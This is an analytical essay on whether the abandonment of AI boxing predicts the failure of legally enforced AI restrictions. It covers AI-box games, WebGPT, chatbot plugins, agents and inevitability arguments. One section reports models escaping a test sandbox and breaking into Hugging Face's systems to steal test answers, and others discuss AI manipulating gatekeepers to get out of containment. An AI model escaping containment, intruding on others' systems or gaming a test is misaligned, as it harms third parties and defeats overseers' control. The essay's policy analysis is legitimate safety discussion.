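# Whether the failure of voluntary AI isolation predicts the fate of legally enforced AI restrictions

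## What was AI boxing, and what became of it?

AI boxing means running an AI system with few or no channels to the outside world, for example with no internet connection and only a few trained operators to talk to. Writers on the dangers of AI discussed it from the early 2000s as a way to keep a machine smarter than its makers from doing harm, at least until they could tell whether it was safe. The companies that later built powerful AI mostly connected their systems to the web, email and other people's software instead, because connected systems can do more. People now cite that history in a dispute about whether the law can restrain AI at all.

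### The idea of the box

Boxing an AI means restricting both the information it receives and the ways it can act, whether through a robot arm or text on a screen. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, discussed it at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and a later journal article, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), condenses his definition to "physical or informational containment, limiting sensors and actuators". According to John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, physical containment puts the hardware in a sealed place, perhaps inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves, since a machine might be able to transmit by moving electrons around in its own processor. Informational containment restricts what passes in and out. In the most extreme case, the AI receives typed questions and can answer only yes or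 no. Bostrom classed boxing as "capability control", which limits what an AI can do without changing its goals.

He doubted that the informational kind would hold, because the person at the other end of the channel could be manipulated. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had turned the same worry into a game in 2002. Two people talked in a private chat for at least two hours, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. The gatekeeper had declared beforehand that no argument could succeed, and if the gatekeeper held firm, the AI player paid a small sum. Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell that March, for $10, and against David McFadzean that July, for $20. The rules he wrote down afterwards banned real bribes and threats. They also ruled out winning by a trick. For example, a gatekeeper who accepted the blueprint of a dangerous device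 from the AI lost only if they also freely chose to release it.

LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* lists five such games by Yudkowsky and 26 by Justin Corwin, and the AI player sometimes failed to get out. The games are weak evidence. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal", his policy was to play only people who already advocated boxing, and both sides kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge the arguments that worked. The games do make it harder to claim that a determined person can always refuse to let the AI out, but they have no bearing on whether a developer would bother to build the box.

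The bigger problem turned out to be that a perfectly boxed AI is useless. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, which is about the smallest opening possible, and found that even this raised considerable problems of control. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that an AI whose computers are buried under a dozen metres of concrete is "safe, but useless". If the AI is instead allowed to talk to one person, Alice, and produce wonderful new technology through her, she will carry out many steps that she does not understand, and the AI will in effect have the use of her arms and legs. On this view, any channel that makes the AI valuable also makes it dangerous, even if the AI never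 tricks or persuades Alice into releasing it.

That is a claim about superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability, and it is much less convincing for weaker systems, whose work people can check. But isolating an AI limits its usefulness whether or not it is superintelligent. According to Danaher, Bostrom noted that containment would reduce what the AI could do and that some sponsors and developers might not accept this. *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's guide to the same chapter, adds that a controlled AI may lose ground to an uncontrolled one "as soon as someone else isn't so careful". The guide also says this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI might be nearly as useful, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

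### What developers did

Many people in those years assumed that developers would be careful. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that sceptics used to tell them nobody would be dumb enough to give a powerful AI much freedom of action, and that its makers would surely keep it in a box with suitably paranoid gatekeepers. This is one side's recollection, but the imaginary dialogue with which Yudkowsky introduced his 2002 game also opens with a speaker asking why one would not "just keep it in sealed hardware". At that time, boxing was a proposal for machines that nobody had built.

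Developers began connecting language models to the web while the models were still weak. In December 2021, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton, Balaji and colleagues, 2021) described an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. The model had live access both in training and in use, but it could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links. It could not fill in forms, and the paper explains that a model able to do so might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. The paper judged the risk from WebGPT very low because of these limits and because the model seemed far too weak to find a way to do anything else. Citing Bostrom's book, it added that the burden of proof for giving models web access should rise as they grew more capable, "even at train time".

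The people who partly relaxed AI isolation had read the literature on boxing and took it seriously. They offered a principle for their own field, but nobody outside it was responsible for deciding whether a later developer had met the burden.

The next step was a commercial product. On 23 March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the chatbot browse the web, run code and use outside services such as Expedia, Instacart and Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) says that users had been asking for plugins since the chatbot's launch, and cites the company's own research suggesting that models with tools would have much greater economic effects than models without. It also warns of "significant new risks". OpenAI's testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails or get round safety restrictions. OpenAI therefore limited what the plugins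 could do. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the environment in which the model ran its code had no internet access. OpenAI acknowledged that cutting off access "limits the functionality of our code sandbox", but believed it was "the right initial tradeoff".

A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, summed up older advice about powerful AI as four things not to do: teach it to write programs, connect it to the internet, offer it through a public API (an interface that lets anyone's software use it) and start an arms race. *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI* reproduces the list and, as its title indicates, holds that all four had already happened.

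After chatbots with tools, developers built agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents the autonomy, controls and interactions with other systems of 30 of the most widely used agents. Yudkowsky and Soares now call the idea that laboratories might keep advanced AI in a box "rather quaint", arguing that an AI earns more money if it can read a customer's email and search the web. They are wrong, however, that developers do not give AIs internet access during training, since WebGPT had it in 2021.

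### Where isolation survives

Isolation is still used, mainly in testing, where engineers run software they do not trust inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep it from reaching real systems. Security firms have handled computer viruses this way for decades. AI developers use sandboxes to find out, among other things, how good a new model is at breaking into computers, because testing this on other people's machines could cause harm.

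That arrangement failed publicly in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, reported that an automated intruder had carried out tens of thousands of actions in its systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. As Kahn and Forlini (2026) recount in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, the models had left their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test, without any person directing them to. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the event clear evidence that society does not yet know how to build such agents safely. Jake Williams, a security researcher at IANS Research, instead strongly suspected a failure of OpenAI's own controls and dismissed its description of the environment as "highly isolated".

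Within weeks, it emerged that models from Anthropic and Meta had also reached real organisations' systems, in their case because the test environments gave them access by mistake. Irregular, a firm that runs safety tests for AI developers, acknowledged that its misconfigurations had let models onto the internet. According to TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, but the company did not begin its review until 23 July. Security practitioners were less surprised than the public. In Axios's *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, the head of Horizon3.ai, which builds agents that probe networks for weaknesses, said his team had seen similar breakouts in 2019. He recommended treating an agent like a possibly disloyal employee, by giving it few permissions and logging everything it does.

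Some in the industry concluded that sandboxes needed stronger isolation, but in August 2026 security specialists were also debating whether to connect them to the internet on purpose. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) presents the argument that a sealed environment is unrealistic, so a test inside it may understate what a model can do. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, argued that measuring a capability means getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", and he and others suggested controlled access for certain models. The objection is that a model with a real connection can reach real people who never agreed to take part. TNW points out that Irregular has an interest in the matter, given its own errors. OpenAI promised to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely, aiming to alert its safety staff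 to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes.

OpenAI deliberately connected ChatGPT to the web through plugins to make a better product, whereas in the test incidents the developers wanted isolation and failed to achieve it. A law might stop developers from abandoning isolation when it becomes too burdensome, but it might do little about leaks until someone learns to build a better sandbox. The August debate does resemble the plugin story, because isolation again has a drawback and some of the people it affects want to end it. This time, though, the drawback is that isolation limits what people can learn about dangerous models, and a cautious regulator might want that knowledge as much as any company does.

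### The terms of the question

OpenAI's decision in 2023 to keep its code sandbox offline is an example of *voluntary restraint*, a precaution that a developer chooses to take and can drop without legal penalty. A *binding rule* is a legal duty backed by a public authority that can investigate and punish. Government involvement alone does not make a rule binding. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI companies to let the government test their models for 30 days before release. Companies could decline, and the order expressly stated that it created no mandatory licensing. That same week, as Kahn and Forlini report, the government placed temporary export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone until officials lifted the controls two weeks later.

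Binding rules also differ in what they require. A *restriction* forbids or limits an activity, as those export controls did. A *disclosure duty* only requires a developer to publish or report something. For example, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces this part of the law. A company can fully comply with such a duty and still connect its models to whatever it likes. Because a disclosure duty barely reduces the usefulness of a developer's models, its survival is weak evidence that a restriction would survive.

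Boxing, so far as anyone practised it, was voluntary, and each developer could give it up alone without breaking a law. Whether its failure is good evidence that legally enforced restrictions on AI will fail too depends on how much legal force matters. One view is that it hardly matters, because people will sooner or later abandon, evade or repeal any restriction that makes AI less useful, whoever imposed it. The opposing view is that it matters a great deal, because a law holds a company's rivals to the same precaution and penalises the company for dropping it.

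## Does usefulness defeat every restriction on AI?

People who think that usefulness will beat any restriction on AI rarely lay the case out in full. They write essays and blog posts, and each presses the part that matters most to them. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A restriction that makes an AI safer also makes it less valuable.
2. Someone therefore always stands to gain by removing the restriction.
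3. Once someone has removed it, rivals must do the same or fall behind.
4. So no restriction lasts.

### The case for each step

A fully boxed AI, which is safe but useless, is the extreme case of step 1. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) extends the point to AI that only assists people. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs, use the example of cleaning a room. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person to push it, whereas a robot can clean alone, and a factory can make a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. They think the same holds for almost every job, so autonomous agents "will inevitably be created because they will provide immense utility". If they are right, a law that kept a human in charge of each task would become more expensive to obey as AI improved, because the human would hold up more and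 more work.

Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, gave an example in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (August 2026). When Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems, it could not use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies limit what their models will do in cybersecurity. Those limits made the American models less useful to Hugging Face, so it used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

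Schneier also gives the best reason to believe step 2. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model free for anyone to run, and he argues that nobody can enforce guardrails on such a model. He adds that the Czech firm Aisle reproduced the results of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at finding software flaws, using a smaller and cheaper model with more sophisticated software around it. So even if every large American company behaved carefully, someone else could supply an unrestricted model. Schneier puts any American technical lead at a few months.

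People who agree on little else support step 3. *If Anyone Builds It*, the website on which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss boxing, predicts that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, control of the future would pass to an AI "grown by a more reckless actor". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". He also wrote that if all the democracies stopped, whether by agreement or by "regulatory decree", authoritarian states would keep going.

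These three steps describe the history of AI boxing well. But they do not lead to step 4 when the restriction is a law that also binds rivals, so the argument is incomplete without another reason why laws fail. Schneier argues that most controls are national while AI development is worldwide, and that even within the United States regulation "will be neutered by the massive amounts of money" in the industry. Amodei likewise thought that even the simplest measures were struggling politically because the prize, trillions of dollars a year, was so "glittering".

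Schneier makes his claim about money in one sentence and names no law that money has neutralised. He calls many measures futile, including export controls, compulsory kill switches and pauses in research. Yet he complains that American companies hold back their most sophisticated models for fear that the government will otherwise ban them. If so, the prospect of a ban has changed what these companies sell. He argues that this hampers defenders and does nothing to stop attackers, who can use other models. He may well be right, but a restriction that hampers the wrong people fails in a different way from one that nobody obeys.

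### Nuclear power, cloning and other exceptions

People have restricted useful technologies before, and Barnett and colleagues discuss two of the obvious examples. Many countries regulate nuclear power heavily, but they lose little by doing so because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Human cloning looks like a real exception, but Barnett and colleagues reply that it would take many decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

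They think the proper test is a technology with no substitute. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to prevent it. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing but still could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

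These cases are better evidence for step 4 than anything in the history of boxing, because most of them involved laws backed by penalties. But a book, a machine's design and an encryption program are all information, which people can copy and carry across a border. They can do the same with a finished AI model, but much less easily with the chips and data centres needed to train one. The list is also selective. China kept the secret of making silk from the West for centuries while Western buyers paid dearly for the cloth, so a large reward does not always defeat a control quickly.

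The theory behind the list is technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley. They point out that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. These cases are decent evidence that somebody will invent a thing once its ingredients exist, but they have little bearing on whether a government can control how people use it afterwards.

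### The critics of inevitability

Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* answered the Mechanize essay section by section in October 2025. The title compares Mechanize's doctrine to John Calvin's teaching that God decides before birth who is saved. Drago, like Mechanize, has a commercial interest in the debate. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on AI that acts for individuals so that they can stay in the economy.

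Drago's most serious charge against Barnett and colleagues is that no evidence could refute their theory. They start from the claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. To account for nuclear power and cloning, they narrow the claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. If a society then gives up a technology, a determinist can always say that its advantage was not overwhelming. The charge is only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues say in advance that AI offers such advantages, so the narrower theory could turn out false. But it leaves them with far fewer past cases to rely on than their opening claim suggests.

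He also disputes step 1. Renewable energy was cleaner than fossil fuels but once less competitive. Governments and investors supported it through its unprofitable years, and it now competes on cost. If similar support could make safer AI competitive, such as AI that assists workers or powerful systems confined to one narrow field, then the trade-off between safety and value is not fixed. But Drago notes that industrialisation began long before climate change became catastrophic, which gave people time to find substitutes. He worries that AI will not leave such a gap, because once it has replaced enough workers, they will no longer have the money to buy tools that assist them.

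Some of his historical examples are weaker evidence. The Aztecs put wheels on toys and never on carts, which shows that a society can know about a useful device and leave it unused. But their neighbours had no carts either, so the example doesn't test the usefulness argument, which is about what happens when a rival adopts a technology that a society has declined.

Drago also asks why Mechanize needs to recruit engineers if its goal is inevitable. The easy answer is that the founders want to reach it sooner. They say themselves that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. But if a few engineers in San Francisco can bring full automation forward, other people can presumably delay it, so its date is partly a matter of choice.

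The image of the stream also assumes that people will never get better at acting together, but companies and governments can sometimes make agreements. Determinism is most believable as a claim about competition. A firm or an army that turns down a great advantage tends to lose to one that takes it, so over a few centuries the survivors all end up with similar tools. This argument depends on how intense the competition is. Where an agreement or a law weakens the pressure to keep up, the outcome is less certain. There is also much more room for choice over ten years than over three hundred.

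Someone who thinks a technology is inevitable can still care how it arrives. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, observes that plenty of water sits in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for over a million years, and that the Amish still exist. It also says that Britain's colonies were all going to leave the empire eventually, but they left in different ways. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. The writer expects great benefits from AI and does not want America to stop alone, but wants democracies to pass laws aimed at critical risks such as engineered plagues. The writer also warns that speeding up leaves society less time to prepare.

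Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, make a more academic criticism in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025). They distinguish people who think AI will probably transform society from people who think it must. They argue that the second group has to be certain that machines can be intelligent, that history will go on working as it has, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They trace this style of argument to the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 gave three reasons to expect superhuman machines. One of these, the human desire for competitive advantage, is an early form of step 3.

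Some of the doubts that Fisher and Severini review, such as whether a machine can be intelligent at all, are less convincing at the end of 2026 than they were when the paper appeared in January 2025. Another of their points, that belief in inevitability makes competitors hurry, does not depend on how good the technology is. If general AI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because "enough powerful competitors" believed that it was. On that view, step 3 is partly a self-fulfilling prediction, and a government that accepts it has one more reason not to try restraint.

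### Three conclusions that people run together

"AI is inevitable" can mean that the technology will exist somewhere, that every developer will deploy it, or that no law can delay or shape it. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

The easiest claim to support is that powerful AI will exist somewhere. It becomes true if one laboratory in one country succeeds, in any year, and simultaneous invention, smuggled machinery and the spread of nuclear weapons all support it. The claim that every developer will deploy powerful AI needs more evidence. The rush to connect chatbots to the web supports it, but no law prohibited those connections at the time.

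The claim about law is the most demanding, because it requires that no rule anywhere affects when the technology arrives, what form it takes or who may use it. If a country kept autonomous agents out of its hospitals for twenty years, its rule would not have failed just because laboratories elsewhere built them. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as proof that nobody can control a decisive technology, because many countries have them. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cite them as a success, because there has been no large-scale nuclear war in the eighty years since the bomb. Both descriptions are accurate. Efforts at control did not prevent the weapons from existing, but governments later limited their spread.

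Barnett and colleagues do not assert the claim about law. Near the end of their historical argument, they allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" and claim only that humanity cannot forgo such a technology entirely. They treat delay as a minor concession and think it undesirable, because they expect automation to bring medical cures and enormous wealth. But delay is most of what their opponents want. Yudkowsky and Soares write that eighty years before the arrival of superintelligence "might well be enough".

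Amodei largely accepts the first three steps but still looks to the law. In the January essay he called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". In the same passage he proposed denying chips to autocracies for a few years and handling the race between companies in democracies under "a common legal framework". By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, but outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems improving themselves. He went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to asking for a slower pace in about eight months, which is a reason to be cautious about anyone's claims about what cannot be done.

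Anthropic's chief executive is also an interested party. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should be policing itself at all. Karpf agrees with the pessimists that emerging technology "bends toward money", but draws the opposite lesson because regulation helps decide what makes money, for example by punishing some uses. If Karpf is right, the law partly determines how useful an AI is to its developer, and the argument cannot treat that usefulness as a fixed force that the law must overcome.

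Yudkowsky and Soares have argued for longer than almost anyone that developers would not keep AI isolated. They see that failure as a reason for binding rules, and they call for an international ban on developing superintelligence, with monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against a state that continues development. Their site includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they present as an illustration, saying they are not well versed in international law.

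They avoid step 3 by denying that racing brings any advantage. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builder, a government that understands this has no motive to cheat. They admit that the reasoning changes if leaders see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, because some state might then take the gamble. Much therefore depends on what governments come to believe, and few governments appear to share their near-certainty of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a similar agreement and argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would call for a response from governments, but it acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. This lack of will largely explains why there is no treaty. It is weaker evidence about how long a treaty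 would last, since a government worried enough to sign would already have stopped believing that it gained by racing, at least until it changed its mind.

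## How much can be inferred from a practice that was never adopted?

Using the history of boxing (keeping AI systems offline) to predict the fate of laws requires knowing whether developers ever adopted it and whether anyone asked them to. If developers had promised to keep their systems offline and then broken the promise, that history would show that commercial pressure led them to abandon a commitment, but if they never promised anything, it mostly shows that few developers adopted the proposal.

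### Did any developer adopt isolation?

No major developer appears to have publicly promised to keep its deployed systems isolated. The nearest thing to a stated principle is the passage in *WebGPT* about a burden of proof that rises with a model's abilities. The passage also suggests "tripwire tests" to catch a model exploiting its access. But OpenAI's researchers wrote it about a model they had already connected to the web. The principle also allowed for connection from the start, because a developer can meet a burden of proof.

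The closest case in practice was Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. According to Anthropic's *Does Claude have access to the internet?*, an undated help page, Claude was "designed to be self-contained" and could not open web links, though users could paste in text from the internet. The page gives no reason for the design, safety or otherwise, and makes no commitment to keep it. Anthropic's *Claude can now search the web* (2025) announced web search on 20 March, and by 27 May it was available on every plan worldwide. BusinessGhana's *Anthropic adds web search to its Claude chatbot* treats self-containment as the company's earlier argument against web search and attributes the reversal at least partly to competitive pressure. That attribution is a reporter's inference, though a reasonable one. Five months before the announcement, Anthropic had also released a model that could operate a computer,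 so by then self-containment can hardly have been a safety rule for the whole company.

### Did anyone ask for it?

Participants in online forums about AI risk remember this differently. One recalls that after Yudkowsky's AI-box games people mostly stopped discussing boxing, and that nobody, including the people most worried about the laboratories, pressed OpenAI or DeepMind to keep their models in a box. Another finds it strange to complain that something didn't happen when nobody had said it needed to, and wonders whether a real campaign might have delayed ChatGPT's plugins by a year or two. A third had proposed training a model on data with no information about humans or computers, testing it in a sandbox and selling the art and games it made. Worried researchers apparently rejected the idea because it would not contain the most capable systems.

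Others reject this account. They agree that most people in the field expected boxing to fail eventually against an AI that kept improving, but deny that the field ever decided it was not worth doing in the meantime to gain some months or years. Some people objected when OpenAI gave WebGPT live access to the web during training. One critic thought that training language models by trial and error on the internet was about the worst direction the field could take. A researcher who had talked to the WebGPT team early on replied that keeping a model offline adds very little safety and makes it much less useful, and that giving a less capable model more freedom would be a better trade-off. On this view, an AI clever enough to do serious damage through the internet could probably do it without internet access. The researcher also believed that the project would probably not have gone ahead if anyone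 had argued convincingly that it was harmful.

All of this is recollection. The first participant admits to working from memory, and remembers two AI-box games where Yudkowsky played at least five.

Research on boxing continued, but with a narrower aim. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) set out requirements for a container in which researchers could safely test an AI with human-level or greater ability. The container had to block internet access, protect the log files from the AI and let researchers restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) followed with advice on building these containers. This research was about testing an AI safely, not about asking companies to keep finished products offline.

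A survey also suggests that experts supported isolation in principle. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI developers, universities and civil society to judge 50 statements about what developers should do, and 51 of them replied. About 80 percent agreed that developers should contain models with "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", for example by boxing them or by air-gapping (physically disconnecting the hardware from networks), and 6 percent disagreed. About half of the respondents worked for AI developers. The survey opened a month after OpenAI announced plugins.

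So some people did want boxing. But agreeing with a statement in an eleven-minute questionnaire takes much less commitment than pressing a company to act on it, and Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements raised agreement with all of them. Support for containment was slightly below the 85 percent average across all statements. The forum participants who remember no campaign to keep ordinary chatbots offline are probably about right.

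### A broken norm or a mistaken forecast

Tegmark describes the history as a broken norm. He presents his list of don'ts as "conventional past wisdom" and concludes from the violations that the industry cannot regulate itself.

A norm in the full sense needs people who accept that it applies to them, who follow it for a while even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, and who face criticism when they break it. The advice to keep AI off the internet fits this definition badly. Much of it came from outside the companies, and OpenAI connected a model while the technology was still weak. The survey respondents endorsed isolation only for sufficiently dangerous models, and WebGPT's makers thought theirs fell far short of that. The models that left OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 come closer to that level of danger, and OpenAI had at least tried to isolate them.

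The forecast that developers would keep powerful AI isolated clearly failed, which is a good reason to distrust new assurances that developers will be careful. But the sceptics whom Yudkowsky and Soares remember were predicting what companies would do when nothing compelled them, so their mistake is poor evidence about what companies do under a law.

Babcock and colleagues made the opposite forecast in 2016 and got it right. They sorted containment measures by how much they burden a developer. Light measures are about as much trouble as using a software library, medium ones involve noticeable compromises, and heavy ones severely reduce the AI's performance or usefulness. Restricting an AI to a few multiple-choice answers, for instance, would be effective but heavy. They wrote that the measures then available seemed too burdensome for competitive projects, and that researchers at the time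 were unlikely to adopt anything beyond light containment. They expected heavier measures to go unused without assuming anything about whether laws on AI would last. If that expectation was reasonable, the disappearance of boxing should not change anyone's view of those laws very much.

### A worked example

Statisticians can measure how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis with a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds someone gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) discusses a more general version, the Bayes factor, which Harold Jeffreys developed in the 1930s. For someone who starts at 50 percent, the Bayes factor equals the odds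 after seeing the evidence.

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that binding restrictions on AI will collapse. If the restrictions are going to collapse, this person sees a 98 percent chance that a precaution no law required, such as boxing, would disappear. If the restrictions are going to last, the chance is still 90 percent, because companies tend to skip expensive precautions that nothing obliges them to take, even where laws work well.

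| Observation (invented figures) | Probability if binding restrictions collapse | Probability if they last | Likelihood ratio | Chance of collapse, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadopted boxing disappears | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 52% |
| Boxing survives anyway | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Legislators repeal a working law | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 78% |

In an imagined set of 1,000 worlds, restrictions collapse in 500 and last in 500. Boxing disappears in 490 of the first group and 450 of the second, so someone who knows only that boxing has disappeared should put the chance of collapse at 490 out of 940, or 52 percent. Repeal of a working law happens in 350 worlds of the first group and 100 of the second, so someone who knows only that such a law was repealed should put the chance at 350 out of 450, or 78 percent. The disappearance of boxing is about 1.1 times as likely in the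 first group as in the second, and repeal is 3.5 times as likely. On the scale that Kass and Raftery recommend, a ratio between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention", while one between 3 and 20 is positive evidence.

The middle row shows why the first is such weak evidence. If developers had kept their systems offline for years without a legal requirement, that would have been surprising and a good reason to think that restrictions on AI can last. Almost everyone should have expected developers not to do this, so the fact that they didn't moves the estimate by only two points.

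Most of the disagreement is about the 0.90. Someone who shares Tegmark's view that isolation was established wisdom might think that, in a world where restrictions can last, developers had an even chance of keeping to it. Replacing 0.90 with 0.50 raises the final figure to 66 percent. The lack of any promise, the lack of a campaign and the 2016 forecast all support 0.90. So does the loss of interest among safety researchers, which is a second reason boxing could have disappeared, unrelated to whether laws last.

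### Choosing the comparison

People who cite boxing usually treat it as one of a group of similar failures. A group of past cases used to judge a new one is called a *reference class*, and boxing belongs to several: voluntary precautions, expensive safety measures, proposals that hardly anyone adopted, and, more loosely, attempts to restrict a useful technology. Only the last class also contains laws, such as the export bans on machinery and encryption that Barnett and colleagues discuss, and boxing is an unusual member of it because no authority ever tried to impose it. Boxing is typical of precautions that a company can drop on its own, but that class doesn't include laws with penalties.

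Counting only the failures makes any class of precautions look worse than it is. Tegmark lists only four rules, all of which he says the industry broke. At about the same time, Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were already practising red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and were working on tests for dangerous capabilities. A defender of the usefulness argument can fairly reply that these precautions survived because they take little away from the product, but that narrows the claim from every precaution to those that take a lot away. Failures are also easier to see, because a company announces each new connection to the outside world and may never mention the ones it decided against.

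The opposite error is to count only successes. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), an opponent of superintelligence says that history disproves the idea that people will build any technology that can bring profit and power. One good counterexample is enough to refute that idea, but it doesn't show how often restraint works, which is what a legislator would want to know.

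Collecting more similar cases helps less than it seems to. With the invented ratio of 1.09, ten independent examples of abandoned voluntary precautions would raise the estimate from 50 to about 70 percent. But examples from the same few companies in the same few years are not independent. The same commercial pressure may explain all ten, in which case the last nine add very little to the first.

### Why boxing is still informative

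The example uses only the fact that boxing disappeared, but how it disappeared is more useful. Anthropic, the developer that kept its chatbot offline longest, was probably losing business as a result, even though its model was good. Willison (2025), a software developer who follows the field closely, called web search "sorely needed" in *Claude can now search the web*. He thought Claude's quality was excellent, but the lack of search was one of the main remaining reasons to keep using rival models every day. VentureBeat's *Anthropic just gave Claude a superpower* describes web search as one of the features users requested most, and the lack of it as a critical gap with ChatGPT. A law that kept every chatbot offline would prevent some of these losses, because users could no longer get web search by switching to a rival. Other losses would remain, since all the chatbots would be worse at answering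 questions about recent events.

Developers also rejected isolation quickly. OpenAI announced plugins within four months of ChatGPT's release, and Anthropic connected its chatbot to the internet only two years later. If a legislature had spent several years on a bill to keep chatbots offline, millions of people would already have been relying on chatbots with internet access by the time it voted.

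Stated concern about risk did little to slow AI companies down. Tegmark points out that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had described the worst outcome of AI as "lights-out for all of us", and that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had advised against moving fast and breaking things. Neither agreed to the six-month pause in training the largest models that an open letter proposed in 2023. Tegmark writes that "No player can pause alone", and he blames the race between companies without accusing either man of bad faith.

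Concern affected details such as the limits OpenAI put on WebGPT and the first plugins. Some people who feared AI also thought isolation was the wrong precaution, so a developer that connected its model was not necessarily a hypocrite. But no developer worried enough about catastrophe to go without a popular feature for long. That reluctance is better evidence for the usefulness argument than the disappearance of boxing alone, because the same money would be at stake under a law. Companies that would not give up that money voluntarily would have a strong motive to lobby against a rule requiring isolation.

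## What does the unilateralist's curse say about restraint each developer can drop alone?

Voluntary precautions can fail even when nobody is greedy. Even if every AI developer cared only about the common good and honestly judged the danger of connecting its systems to the internet, some would misjudge it. Because each could connect its systems without the others' consent, the developer that most underestimated the danger would in effect decide for everyone.

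This problem is the *unilateralist's curse*. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates it with Australia's rabbits. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but hardly anyone did. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few would do little harm, imported a dozen or two from England. They multiplied and became the country's most reviled pest.

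### Five judges and one harmful step

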